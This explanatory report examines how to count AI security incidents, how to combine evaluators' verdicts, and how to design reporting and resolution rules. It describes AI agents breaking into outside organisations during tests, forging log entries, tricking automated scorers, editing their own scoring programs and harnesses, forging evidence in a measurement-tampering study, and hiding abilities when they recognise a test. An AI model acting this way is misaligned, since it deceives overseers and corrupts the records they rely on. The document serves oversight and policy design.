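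| Anthropic's three test breaches | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Gemini's three test breaches | May | Late July to Google; 18 September to the public | Irregular to Google; the Wall Street Journal to the public |

The dates in such a table also depend on the time zone, so a rule with an end-of-day deadline needs to specify one. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, puts the break-in at 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in London and San Francisco. OpenAI's email to the government arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, when it was still 9 September in California.

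If a rule counts break-ins by AI models at outside organisations "by 31 July 2026", and the resolver considers only the eight in the table, the answer ranges from one to eight.

| Record that the resolver uses | Read on 31 July | Read on 19 September | Read on 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' public statements | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All public reports, by date of event | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| All public reports, by date of publication | 4 | 4 | 4 |
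| Developers' own knowledge | At least 7 | 8 | 8 |

A contract that pays if there were at least five break-ins would resolve to "No" using the public reports available in July and to "Yes" using those available in September. Counting by publication date gives a stable answer, but it measures disclosures rather than break-ins. A contract that counts the break-ins themselves needs a deadline for evidence several months after the deadline for events, because the public learned about the Medicare break-in after 97 days and about the Gemini break-ins after about four months.

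The last row is the most worrying for a safety rule, because by the end of July developers knew about at least seven of the eight break-ins, while the public could count only four. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare case by 12 August, but the documents don't show whether the company knew about it in July.

The resolver also needs to know what counts as one incident. Anthropic reports three incidents, but they involved six test runs, four of them against the same organisation. In another incident, a model uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Someone who wants a higher or lower number could therefore count the three organisations, the six runs or the affected machines. A usable definition might count each organisation once for each test in which a model entered its systems without permission.

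A broader definition changes the total again. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of a test environment or faked results. Many of these would not count as break-ins, so this figure doesn't contradict the count of eight.

### What outsiders can learn from the logs

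A company's disclosure is easier to trust when an outsider has read the records behind it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days at OpenAI's offices studying the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, and they took no payment from OpenAI.

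OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done, including their private reasoning. They traced messages back to the agents that wrote and read them. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

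These records also revealed a motive that Hugging Face could not have found in its own logs. An estimated 30–40% of the target programs in the test could not be exploited in the required way, so many agents had an impossible task and began looking for a way to trick the automated scorer. They already knew how to produce the secret codes the test asked for, but they thought the scorer would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and stealing answers seems to have mattered less. The attack could therefore be classified differently under a rule that covers only data theft than under one that covers any cheating by a model.

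The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. They developed a method that made a record show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 of the records, or about 7%, contained these false entries. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but could not rule out more careful forgeries. Agents also looked for ways to delete old entries, but the investigators found no case where this had worked. Anyone who relies on logs should keep a copy where the AI system can't reach it.

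To check whether OpenAI's selection was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their sample were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because parts of many records were missing, they estimated that they had seen a little over 90% of that activity. Other investigators could copy this method, since it uses one record to test another. It can't reveal messages that agents exchanged outside the board, and the investigators found signs of a small number of those.

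Wijk and colleagues state several limits:

- **Scope.** OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. This left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May, as well as their attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
- **Access.** The investigators could not run the unreleased model that did most of the hacking, and they had to ask OpenAI for data.
- **Editing.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it suggested changes to emphasis and tone. The investigators say that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text.
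- **Analysis.** There was far too much material to read, so the investigators used about $400,000 worth of access to GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Sol made errors that they missed for some time. It was also one of the two models in the attack, and they could not exclude the possibility that it had misled them.

Despite these limits, the investigation is good evidence that agents coordinated the attack and of how they did it. It can't show whether OpenAI's repairs work or whether this behaviour is common, because the agreement didn't cover either question. A rule that depends on either answer needs a separate investigation. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

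The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, and during their first two visits they worked with only about 285 of the agents' records. They revised their report substantially as they received more, so a consequence that is hard to undo should wait for the final version of an investigation.

### Reports that the law requires

A reporting law creates an official record by a set deadline, but only for events that fit the law's definition. The most relevant laws differ in what they cover and when they apply.

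| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 | Are the reports public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after the company becomes aware; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | The EU has postponed the main duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028 | No |
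| EU AI Act and its code of practice, for the most capable general models | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | No |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 | No, but the state must publish an anonymous yearly summary from 2027 |
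| New York's RAISE Act | Incidents defined much as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The law doesn't require the state to publish individual reports |

The Act requires the makers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, which companies can choose to sign, sets deadlines in days. Signatories also promise an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

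California's definition of an incident is much narrower than the ordinary one. It covers deaths or injuries caused by a model that was stolen or that its developer has lost control of. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which is a risk that a single event will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased.

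None of the eight break-ins caused a known death or injury, so most of them were probably not critical safety incidents. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. The agents falsified OpenAI's records of their actions during a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program and that the catastrophic risk had not materially increased. The state's official count for 2026 could therefore be zero, even though AI models broke into at least eight organisations that year. Because the summary will be anonymous, outsiders may not be able to tell how anyone classified the attack.

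These deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so they don't speed up detection. OpenAI recorded the Medicare break-in up to 54 days after it happened and emailed the government 29 days after that. A 15-day deadline would have expired by 27 August, two weeks before the email.

A report also has to reach someone who will read it. OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, kept for security tips from the public. Information Age reports that staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and the prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email arrived. The rule should therefore name a contact who is on duty every day and require confirmation of receipt.

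### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The United States has required incident reports for automated vehicles for longer. In June 2021 the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars and cars with advanced driver assistance. A crash with driver assistance counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't avoid reporting it just because the system switched off right before the crash.

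NHTSA publishes the individual reports, which makes its data far more useful as a resolution source than California's planned summary, although companies can ask the agency to withhold confidential details. NHTSA warns that the reports may be incomplete or unverified, and it warns against using the raw numbers to compare manufacturers' safety.

One reason is that some manufacturers learn about more of their crashes than others. A connected car can send crash data to its maker automatically, while the maker of an older car may hear about a crash only if the owner complains. In NHTSA's first data release, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla had many such cars on the road and collected data from them remotely, so the figure doesn't prove that its system was more dangerous. AI developers also differ in how much they detect. Anthropic searched 141,006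 test runs for break-ins, and a developer that didn't search its test runs would have had no break-ins to report.

The raw numbers also don't account for exposure. If one company has 100 crashes in 50 million miles and another has 10 in 2 million, the first has ten times as many crashes but a lower rate, at two per million miles compared with five. Disclosures of AI incidents rarely include the total needed to calculate a rate. Anthropic's is an exception because it gives six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500.

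NHTSA also warns about duplicates. The carmaker and the company that runs the vehicle may both report the same crash, and each may send updates. A resolver therefore has to match reports by date, place and vehicle before counting crashes, because the number of rows in the file will be too high.

The definition of a reportable crash can also change. In 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes in which the only serious result was that a vehicle needed towing, so the count could fall without the roads becoming safer. A contract or safety target that covers both periods would have to apply the newer definition to the older crashes.

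Even a legal deadline doesn't guarantee prompt reports. In August 2025 NHTSA began investigating why Tesla had submitted many reports several months after the crashes, although the agency's order required them within one or five days. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection. Anyone writing a resolution rule based on these data should therefore either allow several months for late reports or accept that the first count may be too low.

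### Estimating the missing incidents

Comparing two lists of incidents can give a rough idea of how many are missing from both. Biologists developed the method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose that one list has 40 incidents, another has 30, and 12 appear on both. The second list contains 12 of the 40 incidents on the first, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is

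30 / 0.3 = 100.

If two lists contain a and b incidents and share m, the estimated total number of incidents is ab/m. Here the lists contain 40 and 30 incidents and share 12, so the estimated total is 100. Together they name 58 different incidents, so about 42 are missing from both. The estimate is rough because the lists share so few entries, and a standard calculation gives a 95% range of about 65 to 129.

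The method assumes that an incident on the first list is no more likely than any other to appear on the second. Lists that copy each other violate this assumption. Suppose that there really are 100 incidents and that the editors of the second list add ten entries from the first. The second list now has 40 incidents, and the overlap has grown to 22. The estimate falls to

40 × 40 / 22 ≈ 73,

although nobody has prevented any incidents or discovered new ones. If the second list were a complete copy of the first, the estimate would be 40, and it would look as if nothing was missing.

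The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both depend heavily on news coverage, so an estimate of total incidents from the two is probably too low. The articles behind them may also share a source. The Irish Times took its story on Gemini's break-ins from the Guardian, which relied partly on the Wall Street Journal. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* also cites the Journal.

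Matching errors can push the estimate the other way. If an editor misses three of the 12 shared entries, perhaps because one list uses the date of the event and the other the date of disclosure, the overlap falls to nine and the estimate rises to 133.

Comparing two lists cannot account for incidents that had no chance of appearing on either. If there were 50 more break-ins that no victim noticed and no developer looked for, the estimated total from the two original lists would still be 100. The best pair of lists would come from people who find incidents in different ways, such as victims who study their own systems and developers who search their test records. Even then, the estimate is better for deciding how much more to search than for triggering a payout or a penalty.

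### Making it worthwhile to report

Tying consequences to self-reports can reduce reporting without reducing incidents. Suppose a rule had paused a developer's tests after three reported break-ins. Anthropic's voluntary search would have triggered the pause, while a developer that never searched would have kept testing.

Google's case shows the same problem with a milder consequence. The Irish Times reports that Google saw no need to disclose the break-ins publicly because its models had done no damage. Google told the three companies, and a spokesperson quoted by Hindustan Times said it had notified authorities. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few AI companies with no disclosed security lapse. Someone ranking developers in August by their publicly known incidents would have considered Google safer than Anthropic,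 although each had three break-ins.

A developer that thinks only about money will report an incident when

R < dL,

where R is the cost of reporting, d is the chance that somebody else will expose the incident, and L is what the developer then loses. If a report leads to a pause that costs $20 million and the chance of exposure is 10%, the penalty for concealment must exceed $200 million. California's maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. Under the EU Act, the maximum for a maker of general models is the larger of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. On these invented figures, the EU's maximum would be enough and California's would not. Damage to the company's reputation would add to both.

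The rule can improve this balance in three ways. It can make reporting cheaper, for example by pausing only the affected test, and only until the developer has fixed the fault. If that lowers the cost to $2 million, a penalty of just over $20 million is enough to deter concealment. The rule can also make exposure more likely by letting outsiders inspect a random sample of logs. If the chance of exposure rises to 50%, a penalty of just over $40 million is enough even for the full pause. The third way is to raise the penalty for concealment.

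The best evidence for protecting people who report comes from aviation. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that kept reports confidential and protected aviation staff from punishment for incidents they reported. Reports from air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Flying is very unlikely to have become 60 times more dangerous, so most of the increase must have come from people reporting incidents they would once have kept quiet about. But the law also introduced fines for not reporting, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from the protection.

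The comparison with AI developers is imperfect because the Danish law mainly protected individuals, such as a controller who may stay silent for fear of losing a job. A company may have a different motive, which is to keep a product on sale. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing serious safety risks if they report them, and requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. This should help when staff want to report a problem and managers don't, but it helps less when nobody in the company has looked for one.

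The evidence on penalties for concealment is weaker. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about six metres. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. It later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty, admitted to filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The case shows that a regulator can uncover and punish concealment when there is video, but not that the fines made other companies more honest. California also took away Cruise's permit to run driverless cars, citing both safety and the company's misrepresentations, and this probably hurt Cruise more than the fines did.

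A safety rule should therefore separate containment from punishment. If a model has broken into a real company, the developer has to stop the test whether or not it reported the break-in promptly. The punishment can depend on its conduct:

1. The developer searches its test logs every month for unauthorised access to outside systems and records how many runs it searched.
2. It reports each case to the regulator and the victim within five days of the date on which it found the case or should have found it under Clause 1.
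3. It stops the affected test at once and resumes it when an outside evaluator confirms that it has fixed the fault.
4. A case that the developer reports on time doesn't count towards any fine or longer suspension, unless it caused the access deliberately or ignored an earlier warning.
5. An outside evaluator searches a random sample of the same logs. If it finds a case that the developer knew about and did not report, all the developer's tests of that kind stop until the evaluator has searched the rest.

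Under these clauses, Anthropic would have had to stop the affected tests in July 2026. It would not have faced a fine for the three break-ins if it had searched every month and reported its findings on time. OpenAI's position would have been worse, because its staff had investigated the 27 June alert and let the test continue.

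## Combining several sources

An incident that a developer leaves out of its disclosure may still appear in the victim's report, and a second evaluator may catch a fault that the first one missed. A rule can therefore use several sources, but it must then specify how to combine their answers into one. There are six common methods.

| Method | How it decides | Works for | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
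| Ordered list | The resolver uses the first source and moves to the next only if the first is unavailable, altered or under suspicion | Events and numbers | A good source that might disappear |
| Majority vote | More than half of the sources must report the event | Yes-or-no events | Payouts, where both errors cost about the same |
| Median | The resolver sorts the readings and takes the middle one | Numbers | Payouts and thresholds that depend on a measurement |
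| Any one | One report is enough | Yes-or-no events | Pauses and other steps that are easy to undo |
| All | Every source must report the event | Yes-or-no events | Steps that are hard to undo, such as cancelling a licence |
| Weighting by track record | Sources that have been right more often count for more | Events and numbers | Frequent questions whose answers later become certain |

An ordered list protects against a missing source but not against a wrong one. The Paris airport station never went offline, so a fallback would have helped only if the rule had also defined when to treat a reading as suspect, for example when it was more than 2°C above both neighbouring stations. A list also lets an attacker force the resolver to use a weaker source by taking the first one offline.

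### How each rule trades one error for the other

Suppose that three sources each have a 5% chance of reporting an event that didn't happen and a 20% chance of missing one that did, and that their errors are independent. An "any one" rule misses an event only if all three sources miss it, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. When no event has happened, the rule avoids a false trigger only if none of the three reports one, so its false trigger rate is 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%.

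| Rule | False triggers | Missed triggers | Sources an attacker must corrupt to cause a trigger | Sources an attacker must corrupt to prevent one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source alone | 5% | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.8% | 1 | 3 |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 10.4% | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 0.01% | 48.8% | 3 | 1 |

The last two columns assume that the other sources report correctly. A developer that wants to avoid a restriction has to corrupt all three evaluators under "any one", but only one under "all". For a competitor that wants the developer's model restricted, these numbers are reversed.

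The best choice depends on what each error costs. Suppose that the event really happens in 10% of cases and that the cheaper error costs one unit. The total cost of errors in 1,000 cases is then:

| Rule | A missed trigger costs 19 times as much | Both cost the same | A false trigger costs 19 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source alone | 425 | 65 | 875 |
| Any one of three | 144 | 129 | 2,440 |
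| Two of three | 204 | 17 | 134 |
| All three | 927 | 49 | 51 |

Requiring "any one" source is the least harmful rule overall in the first column, which fits a pause on a dangerous model. "Two of three" is least harmful for a bet. "All" is least harmful when acting by mistake does lasting damage and waiting does little, as when a regulator is deciding whether to cancel the licence of a company whose model is already offline.

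The first result depends on how common the event is. If it happens in fewer than about 7% of cases, "two of three" has a lower expected loss than "any one", even when a missed trigger is counted as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, because nearly all of the extra alarms from "any one" are false.

A rule that starts a restriction when any one source reports a danger may also keep it in place until every source reports that the danger has gone. With the error rates above, a harmless model would pass all three tests in a round about 86% of the time. The rule should set how soon a model that fails can be retested, and how many times.

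### When a majority is more reliable than one source

The best-known argument for majority voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his theorem of 1785. If each voter is independently right with the same probability p, and p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and adding voters makes it more likely still. For three sources, the chance that the majority is right is

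p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three independent sources are each right with probability p, a majority of them is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The first term covers the cases in which all three are right, and the second covers those in which exactly two are. With p at 80%, the sum is 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6%. A majority of five such sources would be right 94.2% of the time. But if each source is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, which is less often than a single source.

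Independence matters as much as accuracy. If three sources are each right 80% of the time but always make the same mistakes, their majority is also right 80% of the time. If they copy a common origin in half of all cases and are independent in the other half, the majority is right 84.8% of the time, which is half the gain from combining fully independent sources. Copying harms the "any one" rule more. In the earlier example, the same amount of copying would raise its missed trigger rate from 0.8% to 10.4%.

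Sources can share mistakes without influencing one another. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's calculation works only if the truth itself is the latest common cause of the jurors' votes. In a courtroom, the jurors also share the evidence, and if a witness lies convincingly, adding more jurors doesn't help. AI evaluators can have the same problem if they all use one set of tasks, and language models used as graders also tend to share mistakes.

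A good average can hide this weakness. Suppose that 80% of cases are easy and each source gets 95% of them right, while 20% are hard and each source gets only 20% of those right, so each source is right 80% of the time overall. Even if the sources are independent within each group, a majority of three is right only 81.5% of the time, because it gets nearly all of the hard cases wrong. With thousands of sources, the figure would fall back to 80%. The hard cases might involve models that recognise a test and hide an ability, which could fool every evaluator at once. Anyone choosing sources should therefore check how they perform on the kind of case that matters most, as well as on average.

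A simple majority can also do worse than its best member. If one source is right 90% of the time and two others 70% of the time, the majority is right 86.8% of the time. Weighting can correct this. For independent sources, the best weight is

log(p / (1 − p)),

which gives the first source about 2.2 and each of the others about 0.85. The first source then outweighs the other two together, and the combined answer is right 90% of the time. In this case, the weights amount to ignoring the weaker sources.

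Weighting sources by their track records requires a lot of data. A source that has been right in nine cases out of ten could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to over 99%. A source could also earn a high weight by reporting honestly on many minor questions, and then lie about a major one. For rare events such as serious AI incidents, weighting sources equally is usually safer.

### The median and its limits

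For numbers, the median works much like a majority vote. If two of three sources report honestly, the median stays within the range of their two readings, whatever the third reports. With an odd number of sources, the median reaches a threshold exactly when a majority of the readings do.

On 15 April 2026, the second jump at the Paris airport raised the day's high from 18.8°C to 21.9°C. If two neighbouring stations had recorded highs of 18.3°C and 18.6°C, the median of the three would have been 18.6°C with or without the jump, while the average would have risen from about 18.6°C to 19.6°C. The trader had bet that the day's high would not be 18°C. If the rule dropped the decimals, that bet would have paid out under the average but not under the median.

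The median limits how far a false reading can move the result, but even a small move sometimes changes the outcome. If the neighbouring stations had recorded 18.5°C and 19.2°C, the jump would have moved the median from 18.8°C to 19.2°C, and the trader would have won. A rule with whole-degree steps should therefore count a result close to a boundary as uncertain until someone has checked the instruments.

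The order of the calculation also matters. If the rule takes the median of the three daily highs, one person could heat the first sensor in the afternoon and the second in the evening, corrupting two of the three highs. If the rule instead takes the median every minute and then picks the highest of those medians, the attacker has to heat two sensors at the same time, which takes an accomplice or equipment left behind. Neither version protects against a weather service employee who can alter all the stations' readings in its database.

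A median fails once half of the sources are corrupt. The median of four readings is usually the average of the middle two, so two accurate readings of 18°C and 19°C and two false ones of 40°C give 29.5°C. An attacker can also bring the corrupt share up to half by removing accurate sources. If one of three stations goes offline, a single false reading is half of the remaining readings. The rule should set a minimum number of readings and postpone the result if there are fewer.

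When sources have to agree among themselves, without a trusted resolver to collect their reports, the limit is stricter, and more than two thirds of them generally need to be honest. Suppose source A tells B "yes" and tells C "no", and B and C then tell each other what they heard. B can't tell whether A or C is lying. An honest fourth source would resolve this. Digital signatures can relax the limit in some networks, because C can then prove what A sent. *The off-chain reporting protocol* (2024) describes how Chainlink, a service that supplies outside data to blockchains, handles this problem. Its protocol tolerates up to ten faulty reporters out of 31.

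Most AI rules don't need this system, because a regulator or exchange can collect signed reports from the evaluators and calculate the median. Everyone then has to trust the collector, so it should publish the individual reports to let others repeat the calculation. Neither arrangement helps if all the reporters copy their figure from the same web page.

### Tracing sources to their origin

Five news reports of one company statement count as one source. A resolver should trace each record back to whoever observed the event or ran the test, and count all records that lead to the same observer as one source.

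Suppose a developer announces that its model solved 82% of a benchmark, a leaderboard lists the same score, and five newspapers report it. The resolver has seven records, but they reflect only one test if the leaderboard copied the developer's figure, or two if the leaderboard's staff ran the model themselves. Even two tests may share tasks, a harness or a grader, and a fault in any shared part will affect both scores.

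| Second record | Could reveal a false or mistyped score? | Could reveal a harness fault? | Could reveal faulty tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report or leaderboard entry that copies the developer's figure | No | No | No |
| Outside run of the same benchmark with the developer's harness | Yes | No | No |
| Outside run of the same benchmark with a different harness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside test of the same ability with new tasks and a different harness | Yes | Yes | Yes |

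The last row gives the most protection. However, the two tests need separate thresholds, so the resolver should combine their yes-or-no answers rather than their percentages.

Shared mistakes are the best sign of copying. Two databases with the same correct date for an incident may have independent sources for it, but if both have the same wrong date, one entry was probably copied from the other or both were based on the same article. Reports based on the same press release also tend to share details, such as an identical quotation or an oddly rounded figure.

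The press coverage of the Paris case shows why this work is necessary. Kennedy and colleagues and Τα Νέα both credit BFMTV, a French news channel, for much of their account, so their agreement adds little. The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg article that drew on data from the weather station and from Polymarket, while NPR had a saved copy of the trader's betting page. Euronews dates the second jump to 19 April, the day Polymarket switched stations, but the other four outlets date it to 15 April. The majority is right, but the station's own data are better evidence for the date than the count of outlets, and would be even if ten more websites repeated the wrong one.

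A new supplier doesn't always mean a new source. In August 2026 Kalshi announced that it would use data from The Weather Company to verify some of its weather markets. People can still alter a thermometer's reading, though Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, describes such markets as much harder to trade on with inside knowledge because people have little control over the weather. If the company's figure for a city came from the same airport sensor that the national weather service uses, a heater near that sensor would change both figures. A bettor or regulator would need to ask which instruments the company relies on in each city.

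### When one actor can deceive every sensor

An AI system that can reach all the instruments can make them agree on a false result. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. In what they call measurement tampering, a system manipulates several measurements at once to make an outcome look good when it isn't.

One of their four datasets consists of short programs about a diamond in a vault. Three measurements check how shiny the shiniest object in the vault is, how hard the hardest one is, and whether a printed list of the contents includes a diamond. In one program, a robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard, and other lines of code rewrite the functions that report the shine and the contents. All three measurements then indicate that the diamond is safe. Another dataset consists of stories in which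 an auditor visits the bank's website, phones the bank and studies the transactions to check whether an AI has earned enough money. In some stories, the AI plans to forge the evidence instead of earning the money.

In the part of the diamond training data where tampering could occur, 40% of the programs left the diamond safe with three positive measurements, and 10% had three positive measurements but no diamond. A resolver who concluded that the diamond was safe whenever all three measurements were positive would have been wrong in one out of five such cases. The researchers chose these proportions, so the figure doesn't indicate how often real systems tamper, but it does show that unanimity is weak evidence when one actor controls every measurement.

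Roger and colleagues tried to detect the tampering from the internal activity of a language model that had learned to predict the measurements. One method uses cases in which the measurements disagree, on the theory that someone tampered with some of them and missed the others. The researchers train a simple classifier to tell these cases from known clean ones, then apply it to cases in which all the measurements are positive. This method worked best on the stories but was far from perfect. On a fourth dataset, about incorrect programs that pass their tests, no method did much better than the simple ones.

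Combining sources depends on having several good measurements. In a comment on the forum post *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, one reader doubted that anyone could build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI to do. The objection is strongest for open-ended work such as research, where even experts may disagree about whether the result is good. It is weaker for narrow questions, such as whether a program entered an outside server, which both the developer's network and the victim's server can record.

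Later work has not produced a detector that a resolver could rely on alone. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained detectors to flag cases where a model's internal activity differed substantially from its activity in training. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers think such methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses but need improvement for high-stakes ones. A resolver could treat an alarm from one of these detectors as a reason to look closer, but shouldn't treat the absence of an alarm as proof that nobody tampered.

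Keeping the system away from the measurement has worked better. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) tested AI agents that had to improve machine-learning programs and, in some runs, could also edit the program that scored them. Agents tried to change the scoring in half of the runs. When they had access, half of the runs ended with a compromised score, and the reported results were often better than the true ones. The researchers observed no compromised scores when they locked the scoring program. They counted any edit to that program as an attempt, so a few may have been innocent repairs, but the inflated scores suggest that most were not.

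The problem can get worse if agents can improve themselves. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that such an agent keeps its changes to the harness and passes them on to later versions. One altered check could affect every later score, including scores from different tests that use the same harness. An evaluator should start each test from a clean copy of the harness that the agent has never been able to edit.

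A fourth sensor on the same computer adds little protection, because a system that has taken over the computer can alter four readings almost as easily as three. One measurement the system can't reach protects more. In the bank example, the auditor could collect a statement in person at a branch. For an AI agent, this measurement might be a network log on a separate machine whose password the agent has no way to learn.

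### What to do when sources disagree

Taking a majority vote among sources discards some of the information in their disagreement. Two evaluators may disagree because they used different settings or tested different versions of a model, because one made a mistake, or because someone tampered with a result. The resolver should check the settings and versions first, since that takes minutes and often explains the disagreement.

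Sources that seem to disagree have sometimes just looked at different things. *RF-Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that searches for unusual radio signals using several views, each covering a different frequency. With its thresholds set at two, the agent reports an anomaly if at least two views show one. It reports that all is normal only if at least two views look normal and none shows an anomaly. Otherwise it abstains. One anomalous view and five normal ones therefore lead to no verdict, although a majority vote would declare everything normal. The agent abstains because a normal result at one frequency doesn't rule out an anomaly at another. Similarly, a clean result on a hacking test doesn't rule out the danger shown by a worrying result on a biology test.

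This kind of rule can also help when three sources measure the same thing. With the error rates used earlier, two or three positive reports trigger the consequence, exactly one leads to a further check, and none means no action.

| What really happened | Consequence follows | Further check | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happened | 89.6% | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| The event did not happen | 0.7% | 13.5% | 85.7% |

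This combines the low false trigger rate of "two of three" with the low missed trigger rate of "any one", provided the further check gets the right answer. But if the event happens in 10% of cases, about 13% of all cases need the check, and the event actually happened in only about one in 14 of those.

Some consequences, such as a payout, can wait until the check is finished. For a dangerous model, though, the rule should immediately impose an interim measure, a temporary and limited version of the full consequence. For example, the company might switch off the tools that let the model act on outside systems but leave ordinary conversation available.

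Suppose that interim measures prevent the harm while they last, that a needless one is a tenth as bad as a needless suspension, and that the further check is always right. If a missed trigger again counts as 19 times as bad as a false one, the weighted total of errors in 1,000 cases falls to about 34, compared with 144 for "any one" and 204 for "two of three". In practice, checks make mistakes and interim measures let some harm through, so the improvement would be smaller.

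Someone may also create a disagreement between sources on purpose. If a bet refunds everyone whenever its sources conflict, a trader who is about to lose can corrupt one source to get the stake back. A bet should therefore settle on the majority or the median after the delay. With a safety rule, a developer may welcome a long dispute if its model stays in full use in the meantime, so the interim measure has to take effect before the dispute begins.

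A clause for three evaluators of one dangerous ability might read as follows:

1. The three evaluators test the same version of the model in the same week. Each uses its own tasks and harness and sends its result to the regulator before seeing the others.
2. If two or more find the ability, the company suspends outside access within 24 hours.
3. If at least two report that they did not find it and none reports that it did, access continues.
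4. In every other case, the company switches off the model's access to outside tools within 24 hours, and a fourth evaluator tests the model within 14 days.
5. The fourth result decides whether the company suspends access or switches the tools back on. If the regulator has no result after 14 days, the company suspends access until one arrives.

If one evaluator finds the ability, a second doesn't and the third sends nothing, Clause 4 applies. The developer can't avoid Clause 4 by persuading the third evaluator to stay silent, and has a good reason to help the fourth finish on time.

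## Deciding what an automated resolver may settle alone

Somebody has to read the sources and apply the rule, however many sources it combines. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that an expert forecaster needed an average of 13 minutes to resolve a question carefully, even with help from AI. A platform with thousands of open questions therefore has good reason to let language models settle some of them, but it is hard to tell which answers nobody needs to check.

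### How a language-model resolver works

Kota's experiment used a typical design. For each question, a program queries a search engine and collects up to ten sources, none published more than a day after the question's resolution date. It puts their titles, dates and relevant passages into one packet with the rule. A model reads the packet and returns "yes" or "no", a confidence between 0 and 1, and its reasons. The confidence is only a number the model writes down, so someone has to compare it with past results before relying on it.

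Kota gave the same packets to DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-5 Nano in some places and GPT-4o in others. The 1,189 questions came from the exchange Kalshi, whose own decisions served as the correct answers.

DeepSeek, the best single model, was right 82.42% of the time. A program that always answered "no" would have been right 59% of the time. A majority vote of the three models scored 82.93%, and a vote weighted by their confidence scored 83.43%. Kota calls the weighted vote's gain over DeepSeek statistically significant, but the gain is 12 questions, and no test in the paper compares the two methods.

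### Why three models were barely better than one

Three independent models with these accuracies would produce a correct majority about 91% of the time, by Condorcet's formula. The real models fell far short of that because they tended to fail on the same questions. Kota measured this with the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if two models always fail together. It was 0.53 for the OpenAI model and Llama, 0.58 for the OpenAI model and DeepSeek, and 0.69 for DeepSeek and Llama. Llama was wrong on 77% of the questions DeepSeek got wrong, but on only 19% of all questions. All three models were wrong on 114 of the 1,189 questions, compared with about seven if their errors had been independent.

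Accuracy also depended heavily on the subject. The table shows the weighted vote's results in the larger categories and in science and technology.

| Category | Questions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Financials | 30 | 93.3% |
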